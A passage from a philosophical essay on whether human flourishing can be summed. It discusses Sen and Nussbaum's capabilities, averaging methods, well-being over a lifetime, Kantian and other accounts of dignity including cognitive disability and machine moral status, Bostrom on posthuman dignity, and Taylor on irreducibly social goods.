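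Sen leaves partly open the question of how to weigh one capability against another. In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he says that his approach defines a class of theories of valuation and does not pick one. He also describes an early attempt at weighing. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, an eighteenth-century pioneer of national statistics, converted all vegetable foods into units of wheat according to how nourishing they were, all meat into beef, and all drinks into wine. This works because the foods in each group serve much the same purpose. Even so, Lagrange didn't convert meat into wheat, and he specified different proportions of the two for different groups, since a soldier needs a different diet from other people. Human capacities such as memory and tenderness have even less of a shared purpose than beef and wheat.

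Martha Nussbaum goes further than Sen and rejects a common scale. In her view, the central capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, and reducing them to a single number distorts them. Her *Creating Capabilities* (2011) lists ten: life, health, bodily integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, an emotional life, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, the chance to play, and some control over one's surroundings.

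Nussbaum holds that governments must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capacity, and that they can't make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. A state that silences its citizens, for example, doesn't make up for it by building better hospitals. When a poor country can't afford to provide two capacities at once, she thinks it should regard the choice as tragic, because it wrongs people whichever it chooses. A critic may reply that the finance minister still has to choose, and that choosing well looks a lot like weighing one capacity against the other. That seems right, but a decision about one year's budget is far from establishing a fixed exchange rate between them, and the country still owes the people who went without what it owed them before.

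Nussbaum says that two items on the list organise and pervade the others: practical reason, the ability to think about how to live and to plan accordingly, and affiliation, the ability to live with and for other people. A hospital patient who is well fed but has no say over what or when she eats, and never eats in company, gets good nutrition but little else that makes a meal valuable. In the formula, by contrast, practical reason is just one more term and doesn't change the value of the others.

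So Nussbaum doesn't treat flourishing as a sum of capacities within a person. She doesn't simply add it up across people either, since she asks about each person's opportunities and not only about totals or averages, and gains for the comfortable can't compensate for leaving someone else below the minimum. Yet her focus is still the individual. Even affiliation, which takes at least two people, appears on her list as something each person should be able to have.

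### A person who delegates everything

Edith is fifty and has every capability on Nussbaum's list to a high degree. She can reason, cook, garden and comfort a friend, but AI systems do all of these things for her. They answer her messages, choose her novels and summarise them, plan the garden and send machines to dig it. She could take back any of these tasks at any time, but she never does.

Edith would get full marks on both a count of capacities and a survey of capabilities because, like someone who fasts, she chooses to go without. For Nussbaum this is the right result politically, because governments should secure people's opportunities and leave them free to decline. A state that made Edith dig her own garden would be treating her as a child. But Nussbaum also says that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them and slept all through life. She deliberately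 does not give a complete account of what makes a life good, so she can approve of how Edith's government treats Edith without approving of how Edith lives.

Edith isn't quite asleep, and functionings needn't be strenuous. Nussbaum counts lying peacefully in the grass as one. Edith might also say that she runs her household as a general runs a campaign. Aristotle allows that we act through friends, wealth and political power as instruments, and he treats victory as the aim of the general's art although other people do the fighting. This is a good defence if Edith decides what is worth doing and judges whether it has gone well. It fails once she hands over those judgements too, since a general who lets someone else choose the war, plan it and declare it won has done little of a general's work.

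Tasks also differ in how much it matters who does them. If a machine washes the dishes, they get clean, and hardly anyone thinks Edith has missed something. But if a machine comforts her friend, Edith has not comforted her, even though the friend may feel better. When an activity matters partly because a particular person does it, delegating it loses that part of its value.

Philosophers of well-being disagree about how Edith benefits from her successes. As Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories*, Joseph Raz holds that reaching a goal adds to a person's well-being only if she reached it through her own efforts. On this view, the splendid garden does not add to Edith's well-being, however much she wanted one. Brad Hooker replies that worthwhile achievements can benefit people who never pursued them, and even people who resent them. But the garden is hardly Edith's achievement, because software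 designed it and machines dug it. She does enjoy looking at it, though, and Hooker counts that pleasure as a benefit to her.

Some kinds of delegation are not suspect. Nussbaum says that a person with a severe cognitive disability should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them, for instance by voting on her behalf. This help extends what someone can do if she cannot form a political judgment alone. It doesn't do the same for Edith, who can form one but doesn't bother.

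Edith's case also assumes two things that may not last. The first is that people like her acquire the abilities and keep them. Aristotle says that we have sight before we use it, but become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. On his view, a child who grew up living as Edith does would never acquire the virtues she is neglecting. Whether adults lose skills they hand over to AI is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

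The other assumption is that she can really take the tasks back. Sen observes that visiting friends, or following what others are talking about, requires more goods in a richer society than in a poorer one, because more people have cars and televisions. Similarly, if everyone else has a machine write their letters within seconds, Edith might lose her place in the conversation by writing her own. She would then be closer to starving than to fasting, even though her abilities had not changed.

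### Two ways of averaging

Edith's case concerns what to count. Even when everyone agrees on that, the choice of how to combine the scores can decide which life comes out ahead. Take two people with scores for knowledge, achievement and friendship. The first has (9, 9, 1) and the second has (6, 6, 6). Their arithmetic means, the ordinary kind of average, are

$$\frac{9+9+1}{3} \approx 6.33 \qquad \frac{6+6+6}{3} = 6$$

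so the brilliant, nearly friendless person is doing slightly better. A geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{9 \times 9 \times 1} \approx 4.33 \qquad \sqrt[3]{6 \times 6 \times 6} = 6$$

With the geometric mean, the balanced person is well ahead. Raising the first person's friendship score from 1 to 2 lifts her mean by about 1.12, while raising her knowledge score from 9 to 10 lifts it by about 0.15. With the arithmetic mean, either change adds a third of a point.

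In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in its Human Development Index, which owes much to Sen's work and combines measures of health, education and income for each country. Under the arithmetic mean, a country could fully offset a bad result in one measure with a good enough result in another, at a constant rate. The programme made the change so that the three would be less interchangeable. A 1% fall in any of the three scores now lowers the index by the same amount. Nussbaum's objection to single scales applies to both versions, but the new one at least penalises uneven development.

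It is tempting to conclude that flourishing is not a sum after all. But taking logarithms gives

$$\log G = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\log x_1 + \log x_2 + \log x_3\right)$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the scores. Whichever life has the higher geometric mean also has the higher sum of logarithms. In natural logarithms, the first person's scores become 2.20, 2.20 and 0, which add up to about 4.39, and the second person's add up to about 5.38. Someone who believes in addition can accept the balanced person's victory and say that the original scores were on the wrong scale. Hurka's preference for balance is open to the same treatment, at least on the simple curve above, since keeping a product fixed is the same as keeping a sum of logarithms fixed.

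The question then is which scale is right, and that is hard to settle. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 in friendship is worth exactly as much as going from 4 to 8, which may be right but needs a justification.

The geometric mean also depends on where zero is, the problem that Nebel raised about adding up lives. If a psychologist starts the scale 20 points lower, adding 20 to every score, the two people have (29, 29, 21) and (26, 26, 26). The geometric means are now about 26.04 and 26, so the first person is ahead again, although nothing in either life has changed. The Development Programme avoids this by stipulating a minimum for each measure, such as a life expectancy of 20 years. That is reasonable for an index, but it's much less clear what a complete absence of friendship or understanding would be, or why a scale should start there.

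### Lives over time

All these scores describe a person at one time, or on average. They leave open whether the value of a whole life is the sum of how well it goes from moment to moment. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley identifies three claims that atomists about well-being accept: that how well a person is doing at a moment is more basic than how well she does over a longer period, that it depends only on what is true of that moment, and that the order of the moments makes no difference when they are combined. Holists deny at least one of these claims.

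David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and climbs, through setbacks, to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. If the four quarters of the first life score 2, 4, 6 and 8 and those of the second score 8, 6, 4 and 2, both total 20. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better. We also don't read about a happy childhood in a biography and conclude that its subject is already fifteen years ahead, as we could if only totals mattered.

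Velleman thinks good years can be more valuable because of how they are connected to the other years, not because they come late. A man offered ten years of political success might well not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, if only the timing differed. Velleman imagines a politician whose long struggle ends in an election victory, and compares him with one who gives up the struggle because he wins the lottery and retires young. Both might be equally well off from then on, but the victory rewards the years of work, while the lottery win makes them unnecessary. Similarly, ten hard years of marriage look different if the marriage becomes happy than if it ends in divorce and the happiness comes with somebody else, even if the later days are just as good.

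The philosophers Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, both hedonists, defend the view that the value of a life is the sum of the good and bad states in it. For Feldman, the basic units are states such as Jones's being happy to degree +12 at noon on a particular day. Defenders of this view have two explanations of why a life that improves looks better than one that declines. One is that people tacitly add details to the description, such as an old man's bitterness when he remembers better days, which a hedonist would already have counted as unhappiness. The other is that people confuse a better story with a better life. For example, some people judge that James Dean's short, dazzling life was better for him than a long one ending in B-movies and Las Vegas nightclubs would have been. Bradley replies that the short life only makes a better story.

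Velleman anticipated both replies. He says the life that improves is better to live, whether or not it makes a better story. He also says that people who prefer it cite its direction, and don't claim that the pains of age are worse than those of youth. This doesn't refute the atomists, who can say that people are often wrong about their own reasons. But the atomists need evidence that people are wrong in this case, not just that they could be.

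Bradley also argues more generally that the value of a basic good cannot depend on its context. Suppose pleasure were the only basic good, but its value depended on whether the person's life was improving. Then pleasure would not be fully responsible for how well the life goes, and the real basic good would be pleasure in an improving life. Dale Dorsey and Jens Johansson accept the principle but deny that it helps the atomist, because a basic good can be large and complicated. For example, it could be a desire at one time together with its fulfilment twenty years later.

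Dorsey's view is a compromise along these lines. He doubts that improvement matters for its own sake. If two lives are very good throughout, and one gets slightly better while the other gets slightly worse, it isn't obvious that anyone has a reason to prefer the first. But a life that improves usually contains an achievement that took years, which a life that declines usually lacks. Dorsey counts that achievement as a good in its own right and then adds up the goods as before. Raibley finds Velleman's alternative, on which the value of a life can differ from the value of its moments, somewhat mysterious. Dorsey's compromise avoids the mystery and keeps addition, but it has to include goods that no score taken at a single moment could contain.

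The difference would matter to a woman who spends her thirties learning to diagnose rare diseases and qualifies in the year a machine makes her skill unnecessary. Suppose she is soon as content as she would have been in practice. On Feldman's view, she is worse off only by whatever unhappiness the news caused her. If the point of her training was to cure people, Dorsey can say that she has lost the achievement it was for. On Velleman's account, the machine resembles the lottery win and changes the value of the ten years she had already spent.

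## Human dignity and the ranking of people by ability

The years the woman spent in her thirties learning to diagnose rare diseases may have lost their purpose, but few people would say that she herself is now worth less. The formula for flourishing leaves out this distinction between a person's abilities and her dignity. It measures people's value by their capacities, so replacing the town's frail resident with an abler newcomer counts as an improvement.

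Immanuel Kant gives the best-known account of dignity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he holds that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have what he calls an affective price because people simply enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. On this view, the machine that made the diagnostician's skill unnecessary has lowered the price of that skill without affecting her dignity, and a machine with more wit than she has would not affect it either.

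### Why dignity cannot be one more term in the sum

Even if a defender of the formula adds dignity as a term with a very large finite weight, enough of some other good can still equal or outweigh it. If a person's dignity counts for a million and a pleasant afternoon for one, a million and one pleasant afternoons outweigh that person's dignity.

Making the weight infinite doesn't help. Infinity plus infinity is still infinity, so a world with two people would have the same total as a world with one, and killing one of the two would not lower the total.

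One could instead rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, counting people first and considering everything else only to break ties. This gives up the Archimedean axiom, which addition requires, but it means that no number of afternoons can outweigh a person. But two people still outweigh one, so under this rule it would be right to kill a healthy patient to save two others with her organs. On Kant's view that exchange is also forbidden, because one person is not an equivalent for another.

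All three proposals wrongly treat dignity as something to have more of. For Kant, a person is an end that others must never act against, not an end to bring about. Bader therefore argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is somewhat misleading to speak of the "value" of humanity, and better to speak of its status. Someone with that status belongs to the group for whom one's principles must be able to hold universally. The right to vote is somewhat similar, in that a country can have more or fewer voters, but nobody adds up their rights to get a total.

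If a lifeboat crew can reach either one swimmer or five, they should surely go to the five. A Kantian who refuses to add up people's worth has to explain why without saying that five people are worth more than one. One explanation is that each swimmer has a claim to rescue, and the lone swimmer's claim can balance only one of the other five. That may work, but it seems close to the adding up that the Kantian rejects.

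### The argument from unequal capacities

Kant says autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law, is the ground of the dignity "of the human and of every rational nature". This would give dignity to any rational beings who aren't human, but it causes difficulties for human beings.

1. A being has dignity because it can reason about how to act and govern itself accordingly.
2. Some human beings cannot do this and never will.
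3. So some human beings do not have dignity.
4. Those who can do it differ in how well they can.
5. Dignity varies with the capacity on which it rests.
6. So even those who have dignity do not have it equally.

The conclusion of steps 1 to 3 is that dignity is not universal, and the conclusion of the remaining steps is that it is not equal. A reply to one conclusion may not answer the other.

Step 2 concerns real people, though nobody knows how many. According to *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, between 1% and 3% of people worldwide have an intellectual disability, which is severe for about 4% of them and profound for about 2%. In a population of eight billion, that is roughly five to fourteen million people with a severe or profound disability. But a diagnosis doesn't show that someone lacks self-awareness or practical reason. According to the Stanford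 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, the philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone lacks them entirely. Jeff McMahan replies that these capacities develop gradually before and after birth, so development very likely stopped in some people before the capacities appeared.

The same entry suggests presuming that every human being has full moral status, the standing generally granted to adults without cognitive disabilities. Wrongly denying someone that status would be terrible, and treating people as able to respond often helps them to do so. This is sensible advice, but a weak foundation for equality. If tests became accurate enough, society could use them to exclude some people, and by this reasoning that would count as moral progress.

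John Rawls's answer is aimed at step 5. He called the capacity that matters a range property and compared it to being inside a circle. Some points lie near the centre and others near the edge, but all are equally inside. Likewise, everyone who has enough of the capacity has the same status, no matter how much more of it some people have.

Critics ask why reaching the threshold should matter so much if going far beyond it doesn't matter at all. The most promising reply is that the capacity makes someone a party to a relationship. Once a woman can understand reasons and ask for them, others owe her a justification for what they do to her, and being cleverer would not make her any more of a party. This reply seems to succeed as a defence of equality among people who have the capacity, but it doesn't cover anyone who lacks it, so step 3 stands.

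To include everyone, some philosophers appeal to the kind of being a person is. T.M. Scanlon holds that we must be able to justify our actions to any being of a kind that is normally capable of responding to reasons. "Normally" means characteristic of the kind, so the requirement would still apply if most members of the kind lost the capacity. McMahan calls this moral alchemy because it turns facts about some individuals into demands about how to treat others. We don't usually accept such reasoning when, for example, a tone-deaf man from a musical family wants a place in an orchestra.

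Shelly Kagan proposes that someone's moral status depends on whether they could have had the usual capacities if illness or impairment had not intervened. David DeGrazia grants that lacking those capacities may be bad luck, but asks why bad luck should confer a status.

### Dependence and care

In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay writes about her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak, walk unaided or wash herself. Sesha moved into a small group home at 32. The director saw her, wrapped in a towel, being wheeled back from the bathroom through a corridor near the lounge, and considered this an offence to Sesha's dignity. The home soon made a bedroom for her out of an equipment room further back.

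Kittay admired the decision but wondered what the director had in mind. Perhaps Sesha was ashamed and could not say so, or had grown used to other people handling her body. But perhaps she was unable to feel shame about it. In that case, either she had no dignity to protect or her dignity did not depend on her choices.

Kittay thinks her daughter Sesha is due a dignity of her own, equal to anyone else's, beyond any share she may have in the dignity of a species that produced the Book of Kells. That shared dignity is close to what George Kateb calls the stature of the species. Kittay is also dissatisfied with Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Sesha can never have all of them, so Nussbaum describes her life as tragic, but Kittay describes a life with a great deal of music, good food, water play and affection.

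Kittay herself proposes that dignity comes from relationships instead of attributes. Human beings devote themselves to people who may never repay them, including the sick, the disabled and the frail old, and she considers this as distinctive a moral power as reasoning. Everyone who survives infancy has received such care. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), had argued that people become independent reasoners only after others have looked after them for years. Kittay agrees, but she rejects the idea that care matters only because it produces reasoners, since that would again leave Sesha out. For her, each of us is "some mother's child", where a mother is any woman or man who takes responsibility for a dependent person. She holds that the carer's worth passes to the person cared for, and that whoever harms that person also wrongs the carer.

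Kittay says that if anyone in the community would have been willing to take in an abandoned baby, the baby already had dignity and abandoning it was an affront. If nobody would have, she accepts that the baby did not yet have equal dignity, though it might share in the dignity of the species. This is a serious problem for her view, because it gives the babies who most need protection the least claim to it.

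*Dignity And Disability* finds Kittay's theory promising but considers the opposite objection, that it includes too much. People can be devoted to dogs, and some are devoted to cars. Kittay would accept including dogs, because she thinks animals have a dignity suited to their own forms of life. She can exclude cars because she holds that only a being with intrinsic worth merits such devotion. But then the worth must exist before the care, so the care can't explain it. She writes that caring relationships both confer worth and acknowledge it, and it is hard to see how they could do both.

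### Dignity as a gift of God

Many religious believers hold that every baby is cared for, because God loves each one. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* bases human dignity on this love. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with industrial labour. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced the encyclical's publication ten days later.

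Leo XIV distinguishes four senses of dignity, which the Vatican had already set out in a 2024 declaration, *Dignitas Infinita*. Every person has ontological dignity because she exists and God has created and loves her. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer damages his own. Social dignity concerns the conditions in which people live, and existential dignity concerns whether a person can experience her life as dignified, which addiction or severe illness may prevent. Someone can therefore say without contradiction that poverty robs people of their dignity and that nobody can ever lose it, because the first claim is about social dignity and the second is about ontological dignity. Because ontological dignity doesn't depend on achievement, nobody has to earn her worth or prove it by being useful.

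This covers every human being equally, including the abandoned baby. But it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't believe in God, though such people may support the same laws on other grounds. It also raises a theological problem. Christians traditionally say that God made human beings in his image, and if the likeness consists in reason, the view relies on step 1 of the argument again. If it doesn't, believers need to explain why God's love gives a human being a status it doesn't give a squirrel, unless they are content to say that God chose so.

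### Accepting the conclusion

Peter Singer and McMahan accept that moral status depends on psychological capacities and is therefore unequal. *More untimely stuff about disability* (Crooked Timber, 2008), by a critic who heard them both at a conference, reports McMahan's reasoning. Most people agree that it is worse to kill a human being than a squirrel. If the difference isn't a soul or something ineffably human, it presumably lies in mental capacities. He concludes that, other things being equal, it is less wrong to kill someone with severe cognitive impairments than to kill one of the people at the conference.

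The argument is uncomfortable because it starts from a belief that nearly everyone holds, and answering it requires only a reason for that belief. Neither philosopher concludes that a disabled person's pain matters less than anyone else's similar pain. McMahan also wants to narrow the gap between how we treat animals and how we treat severely disabled people, mainly by treating animals much better.

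Even so, few people could accept the result. The Stanford entry points out that treating severely disabled people like animals with similar capacities would allow researchers to use them in any experiment still permitted on those animals. There is also a consequence for social policy. People usually think the case for helping someone with a natural disadvantage grows stronger as the disadvantage gets worse. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, suggests that the arguments for this view may not apply to people born with the most severe cognitive impairments.

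Some philosophers reply that they are more certain of human equality than of any argument against it. Certainty can't settle the matter alone, since slave-owners were certain of their views too. But both sides may rely on it more than they admit. According to *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies*, the real justification for both Kittay's position and McMahan's lies in deep convictions about who belongs among the moral equals, not in their theories. That is plausible for Kittay, who knew what she thought of Sesha before she had a theory. It is less plausible for McMahan, who follows his premises to conclusions that hardly anybody's convictions would support.

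### Machines that reason better than people

If dignity rests on rational capacity and increases with it, a machine that reasons better than any human being also has more dignity than any human being. People who rank the diagnostician above Sesha on this basis would have to rank the machine that replaced the diagnostician above themselves.

Kant's view avoids this. Ability at diagnosis or mathematics has what he calls a price rather than dignity, so a machine could surpass everyone at both and have no dignity at all. If it really governed itself by moral law, it would have the same dignity as a person. It is hard to know whether any machine could do so. Kant contrasts autonomy with heteronomy, in which the law comes from outside one's own will. A machine's principles come from its makers, but that can't settle the question, because a child gets her first principles from her parents.

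On Rawls's view, too, a machine inside the circle would be our equal, however far its abilities exceeded ours. But there could be a smaller circle inside the first that only machines can reach, so a defender of the view has to show that only the larger circle matters. The idea that people owe one another justification helps, because a human being could still ask a far more intelligent machine for its reasons, even if she needed them explained slowly.

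If status depends on belonging to a rational kind, machines would have to respect every human being, Sesha included. The Stanford entry makes this point about Martians. It is much less clear what kind a machine belongs to. A chess program and a machine that governs itself are both software, and it would be odd if the chess program acquired a high status because other software can govern itself.

Scanlon also suggests that human beings have a reason to treat anyone born to a human being as an equal. A Martian would lack this reason, as McMahan notes, and so would a machine. This could matter in a hospital run by machines, which would have no reason to treat Sesha as the diagnostician's equal except that human beings care about her and others should respect this.

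On Kittay's account, a machine gains no worth by being clever, but the account raises a question about machines that care for people. If carers pass on their own worth, a baby fed and comforted only by machines would have received none from them, unless the machines had worth to give. Kittay could answer that there were people willing to care for the baby. Leo XIV's account avoids this problem because the baby's worth does not depend on its carer. On his account, a machine also cannot earn the same worth, however well it performs.

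For Singer and McMahan, a machine's moral rank depends on what its existence is like for it. A machine that reasons better than any human but feels nothing has no interests, so it ranks below a mouse. One with a richer mental life than ours and a greater stake in its future might rank above us, and its death might be worse than a human's.

Bernard Williams thought that humans could reasonably show some loyalty to their own kind even if they met a more advanced one. He observed that humans had never had to deal with another creature that could "answer back" in argument. Machines can now do this, whatever else they lack, so the question of such loyalty is no longer purely hypothetical.

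### Limits and posthuman dignity

People could agree that everyone has equal dignity and still run a society that judges lives by their output. Leo XIV also objects to this, arguing that efficiency is the wrong measure of a life and that people who hope to remove every limit on life misunderstand what makes it good.

Someone can deny that every limit is a defect and still think malaria is one. People disagree about limits like mortality, fatigue and needing other people. Suppose a man sits up all night with a dying friend. His nights are limited and he will be exhausted tomorrow, so part of his gift is that he gives up something he can't get back. A being who had endless nights and never tired could keep the friend company just as long without giving up anything. In Moore's terms, the man's limits seem to be part of something valuable and not merely an obstacle to it. But this doesn't show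 that the limits are worth keeping, because the friend's illness is equally part of the vigil, and nobody would refuse to cure it in order to preserve the vigil.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues for transhumanism. Transhumanists want technologies that improve human capacities to be widely available, and they want individuals to decide whether to use them. These technologies might eventually produce posthumans, with indefinitely long healthy lives, far greater intellects and control over their own emotions. Bostrom calls opponents of such changes bioconservatives and distinguishes two fears that he finds among them.

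One worry about human enhancement is that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading. Leon Kass warns that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes harmful and that we should refuse some of them, such as cancer, dementia, and the human tendency to murder and rape. Kass also cites the contented, drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that these people are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

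The other fear is that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people. Bostrom answers that peaceful societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that the tallest 90% of the population could gang up on the shortest 10% but don't. He takes more seriously the possibility that a single being could take over the planet, and says that anyone proposing to launch a superintelligent machine would first have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative.

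Bostrom also distinguishes dignity as moral status from dignity as excellence or nobility. He thinks posthumans could have both, and more of the excellence than we do. Francis Fukuyama fears that if we stop treating dignity as unique to human beings, the weakest people will lose the status they now have. Bostrom says this assumes that some can gain moral recognition only if others lose it. Western societies have extended full status to women, men without property and non-white people, and he sees no reason to stop there, whether the newcomers are "flesh or silicon".

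The history supports Bostrom only in part. Women and poor men gained recognition largely by showing that they had the capacities for which others respected themselves. Recognising beings with much greater capacities would be a different case. Bostrom also says that dignity consists in what we are and what we have the potential to become, and not in our origins. This would allow artificial beings to have dignity, but it brings back the argument from unequal capacities. He suggests that the status of late-stage Alzheimer's patients should perhaps be decided separately, and the town's frail resident might reasonably want that decision made before posthumans exist.

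Bostrom and Leo XIV are closer on moral status than they seem, since neither thinks a person loses it by changing her body. They differ about what a good life is. Because people disagree about enhancement, Bostrom would let each person decide for herself. But one person's choice can affect another's. If most widows could switch off their grief within a week, employers might soon expect all widows to return to work that quickly.

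The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects to a later essay in which Bostrom, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, treats dignity as a quality. It argues that Bostrom imagines a splendid posthuman world without addressing the many passages in which Kolnai warns against one like it.

### Whether "dignity" means anything

There are so many accounts of dignity that the word may have no definite meaning. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics and that we could drop it "without any loss of content". She thought the word was a slogan except where it meant respect for persons or for their autonomy. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews fifteen years of replies and finds that some of them attacked a misreading of her claim.

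The case of Sesha's towel is a fair test of that claim. If Sesha had no view about the corridor, replacing "dignity" with "autonomy" leaves the director with no complaint. Macklin could say that the director was protecting Sesha's privacy, or guarding against the chance that Sesha did mind. But the director might well have objected even knowing that Sesha didn't mind, and it isn't obvious that the director would have been confused in doing so.

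In his 2008 essay *The Stupidity of Dignity*, the psychologist Steven Pinker added that dignity is relative, because ideas of what is undignified vary with time and place. He also argued that people readily trade it away, as when they have a colonoscopy for the sake of their health, and that it is dangerous, because repressive governments often appeal to it.

If Pinker is right that dignity can be traded, Kant is wrong. Michael Rosen's *Dignity* (2012) offers a way to reply by separating several meanings of the word, including a dignified bearing, an inner worth and a claim to respectful treatment. The patient gives up her dignified bearing for an hour, but she keeps her claim to respectful treatment, which the doctor would violate if he mocked her. Rosen thinks that humiliating people is a distinct wrong, and that we owe respectful treatment even to the dead, who have no autonomy left to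 respect. BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’* describes a similar point by the philosopher Linda Barclay, who accepts that the concept is disputed and unclear but notes how much practical concern there is for dignity in health care.

Jeremy Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) starts from the fact that dignity used to belong to people of high rank. He argues that modern societies extended that rank to everybody instead of abolishing it, so anyone can now demand a hearing in court or refuse a degrading punishment, as once only a nobleman could. This gives "dignity" a definite meaning that Macklin's substitutes don't quite capture. It also suits people like Sesha, because rank doesn't measure ability, and a duke who lost his reason was still a duke. But a rank depends on other people continuing to recognise it, and some dukes have lost theirs when that recognition ended.

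## Goods that people can only have together

Some goods, such as rank, conversation, football matches and marriage, require other people. A duke shipwrecked alone on an island keeps his health and memory, but he no longer outranks anyone. If these goods are simply benefits that several people get at once, adding up the lives in a town still counts all of them, but if they are more than that, the sum leaves something out, however carefully each life is scored.

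### Clean air and convivial parties

Economists call a good public when everyone in a group can have it and one person's use leaves just as much for the others. Clean air is the usual example. Each person in a valley benefits from breathing it, and would benefit just as much if she were the only one there. The value of clean air to the residents as a group is therefore the sum of its value to each of them.

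The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example of a dam that protects everyone beside a stream. The protection is shared only because nobody has an affordable way to keep a single house dry. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, recounts Taylor's story of a richer man with better technology, who surrounds his own property with a force field against water while his neighbours run for their boats. The man gets everything the dam would have given him. In the imagined town, machines similarly let every household have its own doctor and school. If medicine and teaching are public goods only in the economist's sense, nobody loses anything when each household has its own.

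The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls goods "participatory" if one person can enjoy them only when others enjoy them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives friendship, a team game and a convivial party as examples. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, explains that the joint activity is itself the good, not just a way of producing it. Neighbours who pass buckets to a burning barn also act together, but they only want to get water on the barn, and a pump would do that better. Vuille adds competitions, since a chess player gets little from beating someone who doesn't care about winning.

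Suppose ten guests are at a party. Each gets 2 units of well-being from the food and music, plus 1 for every other guest who is having a good time. If they all are, each gets 2 + 9 = 11 units, and the total is 110. Then one guest has an argument on the phone, and his well-being falls to 0. The other nine drop to 10 each, so the total falls by 20 to 90. He loses 11 of those units, and the other guests lose 9 between them.

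The total is still a sum of what individuals get, but nobody could work out one guest's score from facts about her alone. In symbols, the total is

$$V = \sum_i u_i(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

where $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ describe how each of the $n$ people is living. The original formula for flourishing allowed only a person's own capacities to affect her score. If friendship and conviviality are part of flourishing, that formula is wrong. The outer sum, across people, survives.

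Jeremy Waldron thinks that participatory goods are a problem even for the outer sum. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), he argued that their worth is to the members of a group taken together, not to each as a separate recipient of benefits. Conviviality, for example, belongs to the party and not to any one guest. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, replies that this confuses what has a property with who benefits from it. Only a party can be convivial, but the guests benefit. That seems right, since a bridge can be well built and the benefit still goes to the people who use it.

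### Taylor's argument about culture

A culture or a language is a more plausible example than a party of a good that people can only have together. In his 1990 essay *Irreducibly Social Goods*, Taylor argued that a culture can be good in itself, and that this good can't be broken down into benefits to separate people.

1. Some acts are the acts they are only against a background of shared practices.
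2. That background is not a sum of acts.
3. We value some of these acts, and some of the experiences that go with them.
4. We could not have them in any other way, so the background is not a replaceable means to them.
5. So we must value the background too, and not only as a means.

The first step depends on a distinction between plain events and what Taylor calls meaning events. The shipwrecked duke can wave his hand, which is a plain event. He can't greet anyone, partly because he is alone and partly because waving is a greeting only where people take it as one. Taylor also says that nobody in a Neolithic farming village in Syria could have called a woman sophisticated. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, quotes a contrast he draws with pyramid building. The villagers couldn't build pyramids either, but only because they had too few workers,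 and more workers would not have enabled them to call someone sophisticated.

For the second step, Taylor borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *parole*, the things people say, and *langue*, the system of the language they say them in. People keep a language going by speaking it, but the language is not the sum of everything they have said, because its rules also cover sentences that nobody has spoken yet. A speaker has to rely on those rules to say anything.

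Taylor's examples for the third step include heroism, the experience of certain works of art, and relations of frankness and equality, which he thinks people in medieval Japan would have found incomprehensible or even wrong. The fourth step contrasts such goods with the dam, which is only one way to keep floors dry, whereas enjoying a pun in Welsh requires the Welsh language.

An individualist can accept all of this and stop before the fifth step, which is the inference that something is good in itself because we couldn't have other goods without it. Vuille gives a counterexample. Nobody could have coffee, films or music without matter, and no technology will ever change that, but hardly anyone values matter for its own sake.

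Keba objects that culture also depends on something, namely brute facts such as the biological fact that life ends. Cultures may interpret death as a release, a defeat or an ordinary part of life, but biology limits the possible interpretations, and no culture could think of death as salty. If Taylor values culture because human action depends on it, he should also value the brute facts that culture depends on. This would be a problem for him because he wants to support self-government for communities such as Quebec, and the value of biology doesn't support any particular policy for Quebec.

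The best defence of Taylor is probably that culture is more closely tied to what we value than matter is. A pun in Welsh plays on Welsh sounds, while matter underlies everything, good and bad. In Moore's terms, the language is part of the valuable whole rather than a means to it, but such a part may have no value by itself, so this defence doesn't establish Taylor's conclusion. A culture is also as much a part of the insults and humiliations that happen within it. If it is good because it makes heroism possible, it is presumably also bad because it makes disgrace possible, so we would have to weigh the two.

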